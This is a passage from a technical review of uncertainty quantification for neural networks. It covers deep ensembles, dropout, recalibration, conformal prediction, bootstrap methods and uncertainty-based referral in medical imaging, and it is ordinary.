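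Abe and colleagues question whether disagreement between networks explains the success of deep ensembles under shift. For class probabilities $p_k$, they measure uncertainty by $U(p)=1-\sum_k p_k^2$, which is zero for a certain prediction. If $\bar p$ is the average of the members' probabilities, then

$$U(\bar p)=\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_m U\bigl(p^{(m)}\bigr)}_{\text{average member's uncertainty}}+\underbrace{\sum_k\mathrm{Var}_m\bigl(p_k^{(m)}\bigr)}_{\text{disagreement}}.$$

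Suppose one network gives a class a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.5. Their individual uncertainties are 0.18 and 0.50, which average 0.34. The disagreement between them adds 0.08, for a total of 0.42.

In tests by Abe and colleagues on ten kinds of ensemble for CIFAR-10 and three for ImageNet, disagreement between members gave almost no warning of unfamiliar inputs beyond the members' own uncertainty. Both disagreement and average member uncertainty were higher on shifted images, but almost all of the difference in disagreement disappeared when they compared images with equal average member uncertainty. In a separate check, exact Bayesian inference did show extra variance on shifted inputs, so they advise against treating ensemble members as true posterior samples.

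In the same study, an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks and a single larger network both had a Brier score of about 0.084 on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and 0.210 on a newer test set that is harder for networks trained on the original. Both improved on a single small network largely on the same images, and the correlation between their improvements was 0.81 on the ordinary test set and 0.76 on the newer one.

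Abe and colleagues plotted performance on shifted data against that on ordinary data for 137 CIFAR-10 models and 78 ImageNet models. Ensembles followed the same trend as single networks for accuracy, log-likelihood and Brier score, and dropout did not rise above it. They measured calibration with a squared version of the calibration error, because ECE on ordinary images hardly predicted ECE on shifted ones. A low ECE on ordinary data may therefore not persist after a shift.

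This is a strong argument against crediting the ensemble's performance to diversity alone. However, a larger network cannot replace an ensemble for every purpose, because it returns one set of probabilities with no interval for the underlying function. Abe and colleagues also acknowledge that training one network to match an ensemble is not always easy. They did not test ensembles trained on reweighted or resampled data.

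### Benchmarks from 2026 and missing comparisons

Results for dropout and deep ensembles still conflict across recent engineering studies. In *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026), networks predict the results of crash simulations for a car's bumper beam. Intervals of two standard deviations on either side of the prediction should cover about 95% of the true values. The intervals from a ten-network ensemble covered 42%, and those from Concrete dropout covered 100%.

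The paper concludes that only dropout's uncertainty is trustworthy, but full coverage doesn't show that dropout's intervals have the right width. The ensemble's intervals are clearly too narrow. If its errors are normal and centred on zero, its standard deviations are too small by a factor of about 3.6. The ensemble's predictions were more accurate than dropout's, though. The test covered a single component with two design variables.

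Both methods instead produced intervals that were too wide in *Beyond Car Sharing* (2026), a paper on pooling the computing power of vehicles. The 95% intervals covered 99.0% of outcomes for dropout and 98.1% for the deep ensemble. A Bayesian neural network had a median error of 0.8 percentage points at this level, but its average error over many coverage levels was 13 points, compared with 18 for the ensemble and 20 for dropout. The paper attributes the remaining errors to a correction optimised for the 95% interval. Accurate coverage at one level is therefore weak evidence that the rest of the predictive distribution is well calibrated.

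Rankings also depend on whether a metric suits the method's output. *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation* (2026) includes conformal prediction, which uses errors on held-out data to build intervals. The CRPS needs a complete distribution, so the paper fits a normal distribution to each interval's width and cautions that the resulting scores are approximations.

None of these studies compares a fully retrained WBB with a deep Gaussian process on a modern network. *Ribbon* describes refitting with Dirichlet weights as a possible baseline but gives no results for it. *Uncertainty Quantification in CNN Through the Bootstrap of Convex Neural Networks* (2026) bootstraps networks whose training problem is convex, so the optimiser cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. Good results there would not necessarily carry over to ordinary deep networks. The survey *Uncertainty quantification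 for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) covers five families of methods, but does not include bootstrap methods or deep Gaussian processes among them.

The closest comparison with Gaussian processes uses perturbed targets instead of observation weights. *Variational Bootstrap for Classification* (Kozyrskiy, Milios and Filippone, 2022) extends the method of Milios and colleagues to classification by converting class labels into numerical targets. With ordinary networks, this gave a higher negative log-likelihood than Markov chain sampling on five of six datasets. The largest gaps were 0.31 against 0.24 and 0.06 against 0.01. The overall difference was not statistically significant, but a real difference could easily have gone undetected with so few repetitions.

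Kozyrskiy and colleagues also applied the perturbations to a linear model with 5,000 random features, which approximates a Gaussian process. The perturbed model scored significantly better than a standard sparse Gaussian process on three datasets and significantly worse on one. Both models had a single layer, so the results do not show how a WBB would compare with a deep Gaussian process. They report neither ECE nor coverage.

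A basic comparison of the WBB with deep ensembles could use 20 training runs with random weights and 20 without. Jain and Bates needed half an hour per CIFAR-10 network, so these runs would take about 20 hours on one machine. Measuring log-likelihood and ECE on ordinary and distorted images would show whether random weights improve calibration enough to justify the loss of accuracy.

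## Recalibration and coverage guarantees

No method in these benchmarks was well calibrated everywhere, so users have to check the calibration of their own networks. They can also correct a network's probabilities and intervals if they have labelled examples that were not used in training.

### Temperature and variance scaling

A classifier computes a score $z_k$ for each class and turns the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling first divides every score by the same positive number $T$:

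$$p_k=\frac{\exp(z_k/T)}{\sum_j\exp(z_j/T)}.$$

Scores of 4, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02 with $T=1$, and 0.74, 0.16 and 0.10 with $T=2$. The order of the classes stays the same, so accuracy does not change. The analyst chooses the $T$ that gives the held-out labels the highest likelihood, as *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) describes. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) compared this method with more complicated corrections and found that it was often the most effective.

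With several draws, the analyst can use the logarithms of the averaged probabilities as the scores. Averaging can make a classifier underconfident, and a $T$ below 1 corrects this. In the earlier example, the average was almost always correct but gave the right digit a probability of only 0.74, which $T=0.5$ raises to 0.99. The correction applies only to the average, so it does not show whether the draws vary by the right amount.

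For numerical predictions, variance scaling multiplies every predicted standard deviation $\sigma_i$ by the same factor $s$. *Recalibration of Aleatoric and Epistemic Regression Uncertainty in Medical Imaging* (2021) derives the factor from a normal likelihood. With errors $e_i$ on $N$ held-out examples, the negative log-likelihood is, up to a constant,

$$N\log s+\frac{1}{2s^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{e_i^2}{\sigma_i^2},\qquad\text{which is smallest at}\qquad s^2=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{e_i^2}{\sigma_i^2}.$$

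If four errors are 1, 3, 1 and 2 times their predicted standard deviations, $s^2$ is 3.75 and every interval becomes 1.94 times as wide. *Uncertainty quantification by direct propagation of shallow ensembles* (2024) points out that the correction can also be applied to the draws themselves, by multiplying each prediction's distance from the average by $s$. With $s=1.5$, predictions of 18, 20 and 22 become 17, 20 and 23. Rescaling the draws is convenient when the predictions are used in a further calculation.

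Multiplying the spread by a single factor works well if the spread has the right pattern but the wrong size. *Calibrated bootstrap for uncertainty quantification in regression models* (2021) found roughly this for bootstrap ensembles. Larger spreads went with larger errors, but the spread was systematically too small for some models and datasets and too large for others. *How to Train a Shallow Ensemble* (2026) found that ensembles trained directly on the negative log-likelihood needed factors close to 1.

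A network's intervals can also be too narrow for some outputs and too wide for others. In *Bayesian Inference of Primordial Magnetic Field Parameters from CMB*, Pinto Castro, Hortúa and colleagues (2025) trained a Bayesian neural network to infer five cosmological parameters from simulated maps of the early universe's radiation. Its intervals were too narrow for the two parameters it predicted best and slightly too wide for another. Variance scaling improved the calibration curves, but correcting errors in both directions requires a separate factor for each parameter, because one shared factor cannot widen some intervals and narrow others.

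The same problem arises between groups of cases. Suppose two groups of patients, A and B, are equally large, and the predicted standard deviations are twice the size of the real errors in A and half their size in B. The average of $e_i^2/\sigma_i^2$ is 0.25 in A and 4 in B, so $s$ is 1.46. If the errors are normal, the corrected 90% intervals contain practically every outcome in A but only 77% of those in B. If all the draws agree exactly on an input, the predicted standard deviation is zero, and no scaling factor can increase it.

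*Can bin-wise scaling improve consistency and adaptivity of prediction uncertainty* (2023) separates three standards: calibration on average, calibration among cases with similar stated uncertainty, and calibration among cases with similar inputs. Fitting a separate scaling factor for each group of cases can help with the stricter standards, but the factors always look right on the data used to fit them, so they need testing on other data. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) describes a suitable test for engineering simulations, which applies the fitted factors unchanged to other car shapes and to wing angles outside the fitted range.

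### Tuning the Dirichlet concentration

Tuning the Dirichlet concentration $\alpha$ similarly corrects the spread between reweighted draws, which widens as $\alpha$ falls. *Ribbon* tries a grid of $\alpha$ values and keeps the one whose validation coverage is closest to the target.

The paper proves that the coverage of the tuned intervals approaches the target as the validation set grows. The proof assumes that true coverage changes continuously and in only one direction as $\alpha$ increases, and that measured coverage converges to true coverage over the whole grid. The proof does not guarantee coverage for a validation set of any particular size.

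Coverage may not move in a single direction as $\alpha$ increases if the network fits nearly all its training examples. Suppose 97 of 100 examples have zero gradient. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, each draw puts almost all its weight on one example, and 97% of the time that example has no effect on Ribbon's linear step. Both ends of the 90% interval for the function then equal the original prediction. A very large $\alpha$ also makes the interval zero width, because all the weights are then equal. The interval is widest somewhere in between, so two values of $\alpha$ may give the same coverage, or none may reach the target.

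Outcome noise also makes $\alpha$ hard to tune. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.6 for the noise and 0.1 for the draws at $\alpha=1$, which gives a total of 0.608. If the total estimated from validation errors is 2% larger, $\alpha$ has to fall to 0.40 to widen the draws enough to match. If it is 2% smaller, the noise alone exceeds it and no $\alpha$ fits. Estimates are often off by this much, since a standard deviation estimated from 1,250 validation examples has a standard error of 2%.

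Adjusting $\alpha$ also cannot correct uncertainty that is wrong in only some directions. In the earlier damping example, restoring the variance of the flat direction would require making $\alpha$ about 10,000 times smaller, which would also make the spread in the steep directions about 100 times as wide.

*Bayesian Conformal Prediction via the Bayesian Bootstrap* tunes $\alpha$ in the same way. Despite its title, the method has no conformal guarantee. The paper compares it with a Bayesian neural network on ten standard test functions, using 90% intervals:

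| | Bootstrap with tuned $\alpha$ | Bayesian neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Mean coverage | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Range of coverage | 0.70 to 0.975 | 0.75 to 0.925 |
| Average distance from 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.045 |
| Functions with the better log score | 3 | 7 |

The paper's table shows the same mean coverage for the Bayesian network and the bootstrap, although its text reports about 55% for the Bayesian network and describes the bootstrap as better calibrated. On individual functions, the bootstrap's coverage was on average twice as far from the target as the Bayesian network's. The bootstrap's better average log score comes mainly from two functions on which the Bayesian network did very badly. On California house prices, the bootstrap's 95% intervals covered 89.1% of outcomes, compared with 94.7% for Monte Carlo dropout. Tuning $\alpha$ on held-out data was therefore not enough to ensure good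 coverage.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a guarantee that does not depend on the model being right. *The Interplay between Bayesian Inference and Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes that this kind of long-run guarantee matters most in regulated settings such as clinical trials, where even Bayesian designs must control their error rates. The simplest version, split conformal prediction, uses $N$ held-out calibration examples and a target coverage $c$:

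1. Train the networks and fix the rule that turns an input $x$ into a prediction $\hat y(x)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(x)$ between draws.
2. For each calibration example, compute the score $r_i=|y_i-\hat y(x_i)|/\sigma(x_i)$.
3. Find the $k$-th smallest score, where $k$ is $c(N+1)$ rounded up, and call it $q$.
4. For a new input, report the interval $\hat y(x)\pm q\,\sigma(x)$.

With 99 calibration scores and a 90% target, $k$ is $0.9\times100=90$, so $q$ is the 90th smallest score. If $q$ is 2.4, a prediction of 20 with a standard deviation of 1.5 gets the interval 20 ± 3.6. Normal errors with correct standard deviations would need a multiplier of only 1.64, so the spread between draws was too small. Including the noise variance in $\sigma(x)^2$ keeps the interval from shrinking to zero width where all the draws agree.

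The proof needs only exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration examples and the new case is equally likely. The prediction rule was fixed beforehand, so the 99 calibration scores and the new case's score are exchangeable too. If there are no ties, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The interval contains the outcome exactly when the new score is at most $q$, which means its rank is 90 or lower, so the coverage is 90%. In general the coverage is $k/(N+1)$, as *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) derives, and ties can only raise it.

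*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) stresses that this holds even for an extremely poor model and a small calibration set. A poor model produces wide intervals instead of low coverage. If $k$ exceeds $N$, the interval must be infinitely wide, so a 90% guarantee requires at least nine calibration examples and a 99% guarantee at least 99.

The 90% is an average over possible calibration sets. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) shows that coverage on future cases varies from one calibration set to another, following a Beta distribution with parameters $k$ and $N-k+1$. With 99 examples, these are 90 and 10, which gives a standard deviation of 0.03, so a user could easily end up with 87% or 93% coverage. With 999 examples, the standard deviation is 0.01.

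### How 90% overall can hide 80% in one group

The guarantee also holds on average over cases. With a conformal multiplier of 2.56 for patient groups A and B, the intervals contain nearly every outcome in A and 80% of those in B, which averages to 90%.

If the groups are known in advance, the analyst can calibrate each one separately. Both groups then get 90% coverage, with multipliers of about 0.82 for A and 3.29 for B, but each needs enough calibration examples of its own. *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (2025) explains that no method can guarantee coverage at every individual input without assumptions about the data, so researchers settle for guarantees over chosen groups.

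Exchangeability fails when the cases seen in deployment differ from the calibration examples. If group B grows from half of all patients to 80%, the shared multiplier covers only 84% of outcomes overall. *Split Conformal Prediction and Non-Exchangeable Data* (2022) proves a weaker guarantee for dependent data, that coverage is at least the target minus several penalty terms. This guarantee is useful only if the user can show that those terms are small. Repeated measurements are also a problem, because scans of patients already in the training set are easier to predict than scans of new patients, but this problem is easier to avoid. *From Pixels to Newtons* (2026), which estimates forces in joints from video, avoids it by fitting each patient's scale factors only on errors from other patients.

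Ho, Ortner and Wang (2025), in *Flexible Uncertainty Calibration for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials*, tested finer corrections to the uncertainties of a network that predicts the forces on atoms. On lithium chloride, the rank correlation between the original uncertainties and the actual errors was 0.386. The usual conformal method left it unchanged because multiplying every uncertainty by the same number does not change their order. Using separate multipliers for four classes of atomic surroundings raised the correlation to 0.420, and using a small neural network to learn a multiplier for each atom's surroundings raised it to 0.589.

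The learned multipliers also helped on catalyst surfaces containing platinum, an element absent from the calibration data, where the ordinary correlation between uncertainty and error rose from 0.347 to 0.677. Ho and colleagues then used the uncertainties to pick the configuration with the largest force error from each group of three in a simulation. They picked correctly 30% of the time with the original uncertainties, about as often as by guessing, and 70% of the time with the learned multipliers.

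The learned multipliers have no coverage guarantee, because Ho and colleagues trained them to match the sizes of the errors. An analyst could restore the guarantee by using the corrected uncertainty as a new $\sigma(x)$ and running the conformal procedure on fresh calibration data. The proof holds for any rule for $\sigma(x)$ that is fixed before calibration.

### Reusing bootstrap fits

Split conformal prediction uses up labelled examples that could have gone into training. Kim, Xu and Barber (2020), in *Predictive Inference Is Free with the Jackknife+-after-Bootstrap*, avoid this by testing each training example on the bootstrap networks that never saw it:

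1. Train $B$ networks on resamples drawn with replacement.
2. For each example $i$, average only the networks whose resamples left it out. Call this average $\hat\mu_{-i}$ and its error on the example $R_i=|y_i-\hat\mu_{-i}(x_i)|$.
3. For a new input $x$, compute $\hat\mu_{-i}(x)-R_i$ and $\hat\mu_{-i}(x)+R_i$ for every $i$.
4. With 99 examples and a 90% target, run the interval from the 10th smallest of the lower values to the 90th smallest of the upper ones.

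The guarantee is weaker than for split conformal prediction. The miss rate can be up to twice the target, so intervals designed for 90% coverage are guaranteed only 80%. *Predictive inference with the jackknife+* (2019) proves the same bound for the parent method, which retrains the model without each example in turn. It also shows that no such bound exists for the older jackknife, which centres the interval on the prediction of a model trained on all the data. That model is trained on one more example than the models used to calculate the errors, so its error on a new case is not quite comparable with theirs.

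The proof for the bootstrap version requires the number of networks to be random. Each training example appears in some resamples but the new case appears in none, so the two are not treated alike. Kim and colleagues restore the symmetry by imagining resamples drawn from all $n+1$ cases and keeping only those without the new one. The number kept, and so the number of networks, follows a binomial distribution. They expect a fixed number to make little difference in practice when there are many networks.

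The method's coverage was close to 90% in every test on three real datasets with ridge regression, random forests and neural networks, although each test used only 40 training examples and ten random splits. With full-size resamples, the method needed about 55 model fits on average, compared with 800 for applying the parent method to an ensemble of 20.

Exponential weights cannot replace resampling here because they never leave an example out, so step 2 would have no networks to average. Treating a very small weight as zero would not be safe, because a large network may fit an example exactly at any positive weight. The network's error on that example would then be zero, and the interval would be far too narrow.

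A WBB user can get around this by leaving out a random subset of examples in each run and drawing exponential weights for the rest. The guarantee still applies because the theorem covers subsampling without replacement and allows randomness in the training method, as long as the method treats all examples alike. Leaving out 20% of the data in each run reduces accuracy less than leaving out 37%, but it also means fewer runs can be used to test each example.

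### When the target is never observed

All these corrections compare predictions with outcomes, so they cannot check an interval for something nobody observes directly, such as the average risk in a population. Any guarantee of that interval's coverage has to come from theory. *Concentration and Calibration in Predictive Bayesian Inference* (Frazier and Wang, 2026) shows how such an interval can centre on the truth and still have the wrong width.

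In predictive Bayesian inference, the analyst chooses a model for the next observation, simulates a long continuation of the data, and computes the quantity of interest from the result. Repeating this gives a posterior for that quantity. Rubin's Bayesian bootstrap is the special case in which each simulated observation copies a randomly chosen earlier observation, real or simulated.

Frazier and Wang prove that, under regularity conditions, this posterior concentrates on the value that the predictive model implies. For a mean, that is the true value if the model gets the mean right. But the width of the posterior depends on the model's variance, $V_{\text{model}}$, while the actual error of the estimate depends on the true variance, $V_{\text{true}}$. In large samples, a 95% interval therefore has coverage

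$$2\,\Phi\!\left(1.96\sqrt{V_{\text{model}}/V_{\text{true}}}\right)-1,$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. If the model's variance is half the true one, coverage is 83% however much data there is.

In the simulations with a halved variance, coverage was lower still, between 71% and 75%, probably because the model keeps updating its variance from its own simulated observations. If each step halves the current variance, the effective variance of the posterior is about a third of the correct variance, which gives 74% coverage.

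Coverage can be worse for quantiles. Two published methods designed for quantiles were used to construct 95% intervals for the 95th percentile of normally distributed data. With 100 observations, the intervals contained the true value in 27% and 24% of trials, and with 500 observations, in only 2.5%. The estimates were biased, so more data narrowed the intervals around the wrong value. The same methods' intervals for the median contained the true value in at least 96% of trials.

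Frazier and Wang propose a check that simulates datasets from the predictive model and compares a chosen statistic with its value in the real data. When they applied a normal model to skewed data, a check on the variance never flagged a problem, while a check on the skewness flagged one in at least 99% of trials. The first result fit the model's intervals for the mean, which had close to the right coverage, and the second fit its intervals for the 95th percentile, whose coverage fell from 51% to 10% as the sample grew from 100 to 500. The analyst therefore has to choose a statistic that suits the quantity being estimated.

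They also suggest that repeating the whole procedure on bootstrapped datasets could make the intervals wide enough, but they don't test this. For a neural network this would take a lot of compute, since 100 draws for each of 20 datasets would require 2,000 training runs.

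## Decisions where errors are costly

An interval with 90% coverage and a classifier with a low ECE can both lead to bad decisions, because different errors rarely do equal harm. Suppose that ordering a biopsy does 1 unit of harm and missing a disease does 50. If a patient has the disease with probability $p$, not ordering a biopsy does $50p$ units of harm on average, so a biopsy is the better choice whenever $p$ exceeds 1/50, or 0.02. Now suppose that a network gives every patient in a group a probability of 0.01, but 3% of them have the disease. Its ECE is only 0.02. A doctor who relies on it orders no biopsies, and the average harm is 1.5 units per patient, whereas biopsies for everyone would reduce it to 1.

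The error would also barely change the Brier score, adding only 0.0004. A network that predicts 0.30 where the true frequency is 0.50 has an ECE of 0.20 but still leads to the right decision. Miscalibration harms this decision only when it puts the predicted probability on the wrong side of the 0.02 threshold.

Expected loss depends on the average of the draws, so taking a vote among them can give the wrong answer. Suppose a patient's estimated risk is 0.005 in nine of ten draws and 0.20 in the tenth. Nine draws are below the threshold for acting, but the average, 0.0245, is above it, so acting has the lower expected loss.

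The spread matters once the doctor has another option, such as asking a specialist. If the specialist could find out which draw is right, the expected cost would be 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.325, compared with 1 for acting at once, so the consultation is worth up to 0.675. If all ten draws gave a risk of 0.0245, the average would be the same, but the specialist would have no disagreement to resolve.

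### Ranking, tails and joint predictions

Ranking cases for human review is usually the easiest task, because it depends only on the order of the uncertainties, not their size. A few draws are often enough if the ranking uses the averaged probability. In *TrustNet*, which detects strokes in brain scans with Monte Carlo dropout, accuracy levelled off at around ten passes.

Ranking inputs by how much the draws disagree requires more draws. Suppose the standard deviation of the draws is 1.5 times as large for one input as for another. If the draws are normally distributed and independent between the two inputs, five draws per input give the wrong order 23% of the time, and 25 draws do so about 3% of the time. *Deep learning-based genetic disease prediction with Monte Carlo (MC) dropout uncertainty estimation* found that its uncertainty estimates took 50 to 100 passes to stabilize.

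Someone designing a flood barrier needs an accurate extreme quantile, such as the water level that is exceeded in only one year in a thousand. Five draws have only a 5% chance of including a value from the top 1% of their own distribution, and raising that chance to 95% takes 299 draws. If each draw also predicts the noise, most of the tail may come from the noise distribution, and a few draws can then be enough. But the noise distribution must have the right shape, because more draws would not correct a wrong one. Suppose a network uses normal noise with the correct variance, while the real errors follow a $t$ distribution with three degrees of freedom. Its 90% intervals are slightly too wide, containing 93% of outcomes, but outcomes exceed its one-in-a-thousand level about six times as often as they should.

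Other decisions depend on predictions for many inputs at once. Suppose a hospital has 18 intensive care beds and 100 patients, each with a 10% chance of needing one. If the patients' outcomes are independent, the probability of having too few beds is 0.5%. But suppose the network is unsure about the disease, so that half its draws give every patient a 5% risk and the other half give every patient a 15% risk. The probability of having too few beds is then 8%. A calibration test on single patients can't distinguish the two cases, because each patient's average risk is 10% in both.

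To get the joint prediction, the analyst must add up the expected cases within each draw before comparing draws. With dropout, the analyst must also switch off the same units for all 100 patients within a draw, whereas ordinary software often picks new ones for each input. A handful of draws can show that the patients' risks move together but is likely to miss a rare scenario. If one draw in 20 would predict a disaster, a set of five draws has only a 23% chance of including one that does. Osband, Wen and colleagues tested joint predictions on artificial data in *The Neural Testbed* (2022). Some popular methods predicted single outcomes accurately but did poorly on joint predictions, and the quality of their joint predictions determined how well the methods did in later decision tasks.

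### Penalising two kinds of risk separately

A decision-maker may want to avoid options that the model has learned little about, or options whose results vary a lot by chance. *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2017) describes a method that lets the user penalise these risks separately. The method trains a Bayesian neural network on records of how a machine behaved, then uses it to simulate the machine under a candidate policy, a rule that chooses an action in each situation. For each draw of the parameters, it runs several simulations with different random noise.

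If $c_t$ is the cost at step $t$ and $\theta$ the parameters, they choose the policy that minimises

$$\mathbb E\Bigl[\sum_t c_t\Bigr]+\sum_t\sqrt{\beta^2\,\mathrm{Var}_\theta\bigl(\mathbb E[c_t\mid\theta]\bigr)+\gamma^2\,\mathbb E_\theta\bigl[\mathrm{Var}(c_t\mid\theta)\bigr]}.$$

The variance multiplied by $\beta^2$ is epistemic because it measures how much the expected cost differs between draws. The variance multiplied by $\gamma^2$ is aleatoric because it measures how much the cost varies between simulations that share the same parameters. Setting $\beta=\gamma$ gives the usual penalty on total risk.

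Consider two policies for a single step. With policy A, half the draws predict a cost of 8 and half predict 12, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. With policy B, every draw predicts 10.5, and the noise has a standard deviation of 3.

| Penalty | Score of A | Score of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 | 10.5 | A |
| Epistemic only, $\beta=1$ | 12.0 | 10.5 | B |
| Aleatoric only, $\gamma=1$ | 11.0 | 13.5 | A |
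| Both equal to 1 | 12.2 | 13.5 | A |

Depeweg and colleagues tested the criterion on two simulators and found that the right balance between epistemic and aleatoric penalties depends on the problem. The simulators let them measure each policy's real cost and compare it with the network's prediction. On a simulator of industrial machinery, ignoring risk led to high costs and poor predictions. Penalising only epistemic risk gave the best trade-off between cost and prediction error, and adding an aleatoric penalty made it worse. On a wind-turbine simulator, the best policies had a large aleatoric penalty ($\gamma=7.5$), probably because turbulence is a major source of cost there.

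The epistemic term equals the expected squared prediction error only if the true parameters behave like another draw. Raising $\beta$ can make up for a spread that is too small for every action, but not for one that is too small only for some, because it scales them all by the same factor. The split between the two variances can also be wrong, even when the network fits the data well. *Mitigating the Effects of Non-Identifiability on Inference for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) found this problem when a common variational method was used to train this type of network.

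### Referring uncertain medical cases

In medicine, the usual plan is for software to handle the cases where its uncertainty is low and pass the others to a doctor. Koole, Guo and Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty Identifies Difficult Samples Across Methods*, tested this on skin lesions, using 92,092 images from 18 sources. They compared five uncertainty methods, with five draws for each method that needs several. The deep ensemble, classifying lesions as malignant or non-malignant, was wrong on 7.4% of 5,920 test images. Setting aside the 20% of images with the most uncertain predictions reduced the error rate on the rest to 2.5%, which means the deferred images contained about 73% of the errors.

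The methods agreed fairly well on which images were difficult, with rank correlations between 0.54 and 0.91, but their expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.013 for the ensemble to 0.057 for a variant of dropout. A single ordinary network ranked its errors nearly as well as the ensemble and dropout, with an average error rate over all possible referral rates of 0.016, compared with 0.012 for the ensemble and 0.014 for dropout. No doctor reviewed the referred images, so the results don't show how many errors referral would have corrected.

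The ranking failed on the most misleading images. When all four of the other methods misclassified a lesion, a method's average uncertainty fell. A rule that refers only uncertain cases would miss many of these errors. *Causal Uncertainty-Decomposed Ensemble Learning for Confounding-Aware Skin Cancer Detection in Dermoscopic Images* also reports that confident errors remained after referral, although referring 20% of cases raised accuracy on the rest from 89.7% to 95.1%.

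Disagreement between draws is often a worse guide to errors than the averaged probability. Sadib, Mukit and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification*, trained five networks with different seeds to recognise malignant thyroid nodules. Averaged over all referral rates, the error among retained images was 0.045 when they ranked cases by mutual information, which measures disagreement between the networks, and 0.031 when they ranked them by the ensemble's confidence. A single network ranked by confidence scored 0.032, so most of the benefit did not require an ensemble. *Uncertainty-Aware Explainable AI for Pancreatic Cysts* likewise found total uncertainty more reliable than epistemic uncertainty for referral.

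A likely reason is that many errors occur on ambiguous images, where all the networks correctly give probabilities near one half. Mutual information is close to zero for such images, but a specialist may still help by using the patient's history or ordering another test.

A Dutch study by Verboom and colleagues came closer to measuring the final outcome, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025). The study used 41,469 past screening mammograms from 15,522 women, half to set the thresholds and half to test them. If the software was certain, it decided alone whether to recall a woman. Otherwise, two radiologists read the images.

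The software handled 38% of the test examinations. Per 1,000 examinations, the strategy would have detected 6.6 cancers and recalled 23.7 women, compared with 6.7 and 23.9 when two radiologists read every examination. It would have missed one cancer that the radiologists had found, because the software classified that examination as normal with high certainty.

*AI Guided Hybrid Reading Maintains Mammography Accuracy* found that radiologists had to read 91% of examinations to match standard screening when the malignancy score alone, without an uncertainty estimate, decided which ones they received. The study also compared eight uncertainty measures, some based on dropout, and the simpler ones did at least as well as the ones that needed more computation. The best was the entropy of the average malignancy probability for the most suspicious region, which does not measure disagreement between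 draws. The study simulated decisions on old examinations from one screening unit, so it could not show how radiologists would behave if they saw only the difficult cases.

### Referral at another hospital

Sadib and colleagues also applied their thyroid networks to 614 images from a different dataset, without changing any thresholds. The system could suggest no biopsy, recommend one, or refer the image to a radiologist. The table compares the two datasets using the same policy, which initially lets through the 80% of development images with the least disagreement.

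| | Original dataset | New dataset |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.014 | 0.190 |
| Chance of scoring a malignant image above a benign one | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Share referred to a radiologist | 31% | 63% |
| Malignant share of biopsy recommendations | 95% | 62% |

Part of the fall in the last row occurred because only 38% of the new images were malignant, compared with 71% of the original ones. If the networks had performed equally well on each class, this difference would have lowered the malignant share of biopsy recommendations to about 83%. The rest of the fall reflects worse performance. The main external test used a stricter policy, which referred 84% of the new images.

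The higher referral rate gave some protection, and no malignant image received a suggestion of no biopsy. However, only six images received that suggestion, which is too few to judge safety. On the original dataset, 14 of the 443 images given that suggestion (3.2%) were malignant, although the team had chosen the thresholds to keep the share at or below 2%.

*Uncertainty-Aware Last-Layer Adaptation of RETFound for Referable Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* (2026) screens for eye disease using a network whose last layer is an approximate Gaussian process. On images from the original dataset, 73 of 366 cases were referred, and the network missed no disease in the rest. When about the same share was referred on a second dataset, it missed 519 cases. The paper attributes this to poor ranking as well as poor calibration, so rescaling the uncertainties would not have solved the problem.

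*Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) tested several ensemble methods on tissue images from clinics that were not in the training data. One method became less accurate on the remaining cases as it rejected more of those it rated uncertain. Rejecting cases at random would have left accuracy unchanged on average.

In *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains*, a change in image resolution affected accuracy far more than the choice of uncertainty score. On images like the training data, ranking cases by an ensemble's entropy gave an accuracy of 0.996, averaged over all referral rates, and ranking them by a single network's confidence gave 0.994. At a different resolution, the figures were 0.786 and 0.779. These averages weight a missed disease and a false alarm equally, so they are a poor measure of safety when a miss is 50 times as harmful.

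These medical studies support referral based on averaged predictions, but none of them used random observation weights, so they don't show that WBB draws have the right spread for medical decisions.

### Choosing actions in order to learn

In exploration, a program makes repeated choices and learns only from the options it tries. The simplest version is a bandit problem, where the program chooses among several options with unknown average rewards. One approach is to pick a draw at random and choose the option with the highest predicted reward under that draw. The program then tries options with high predicted rewards under some draws, and stops trying them once their predicted rewards are low under all the draws.

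The width of the spread then affects which data the program collects. Suppose a familiar option pays 0.5 on average and a new one would pay 0.6, but ten draws for the new option scatter around 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.1. There is an 18% chance that no draw exceeds 0.5, in which case the program never tries the better option. With a standard deviation of 0.05, the chance rises to 79%. A spread that is too wide wastes some trials, but the resulting data can correct it, whereas a spread that is too narrow may keep the program from ever collecting the data that would correct it.

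*Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* applied the idea to video games. Its network had ten output branches, called heads, and the program followed one randomly chosen head for a whole episode so that it could carry out a long plan. In the Atari games, all ten heads trained on the same data and differed through their random starting parameters. The gains therefore came from those differences and from following one head consistently, not from resampling the data. Osband and colleagues later found that such ensembles needed random prior functions to solve the hardest exploration tasks. Both papers measured the rewards that the programs earned, which does not establish that the spread was calibrated.

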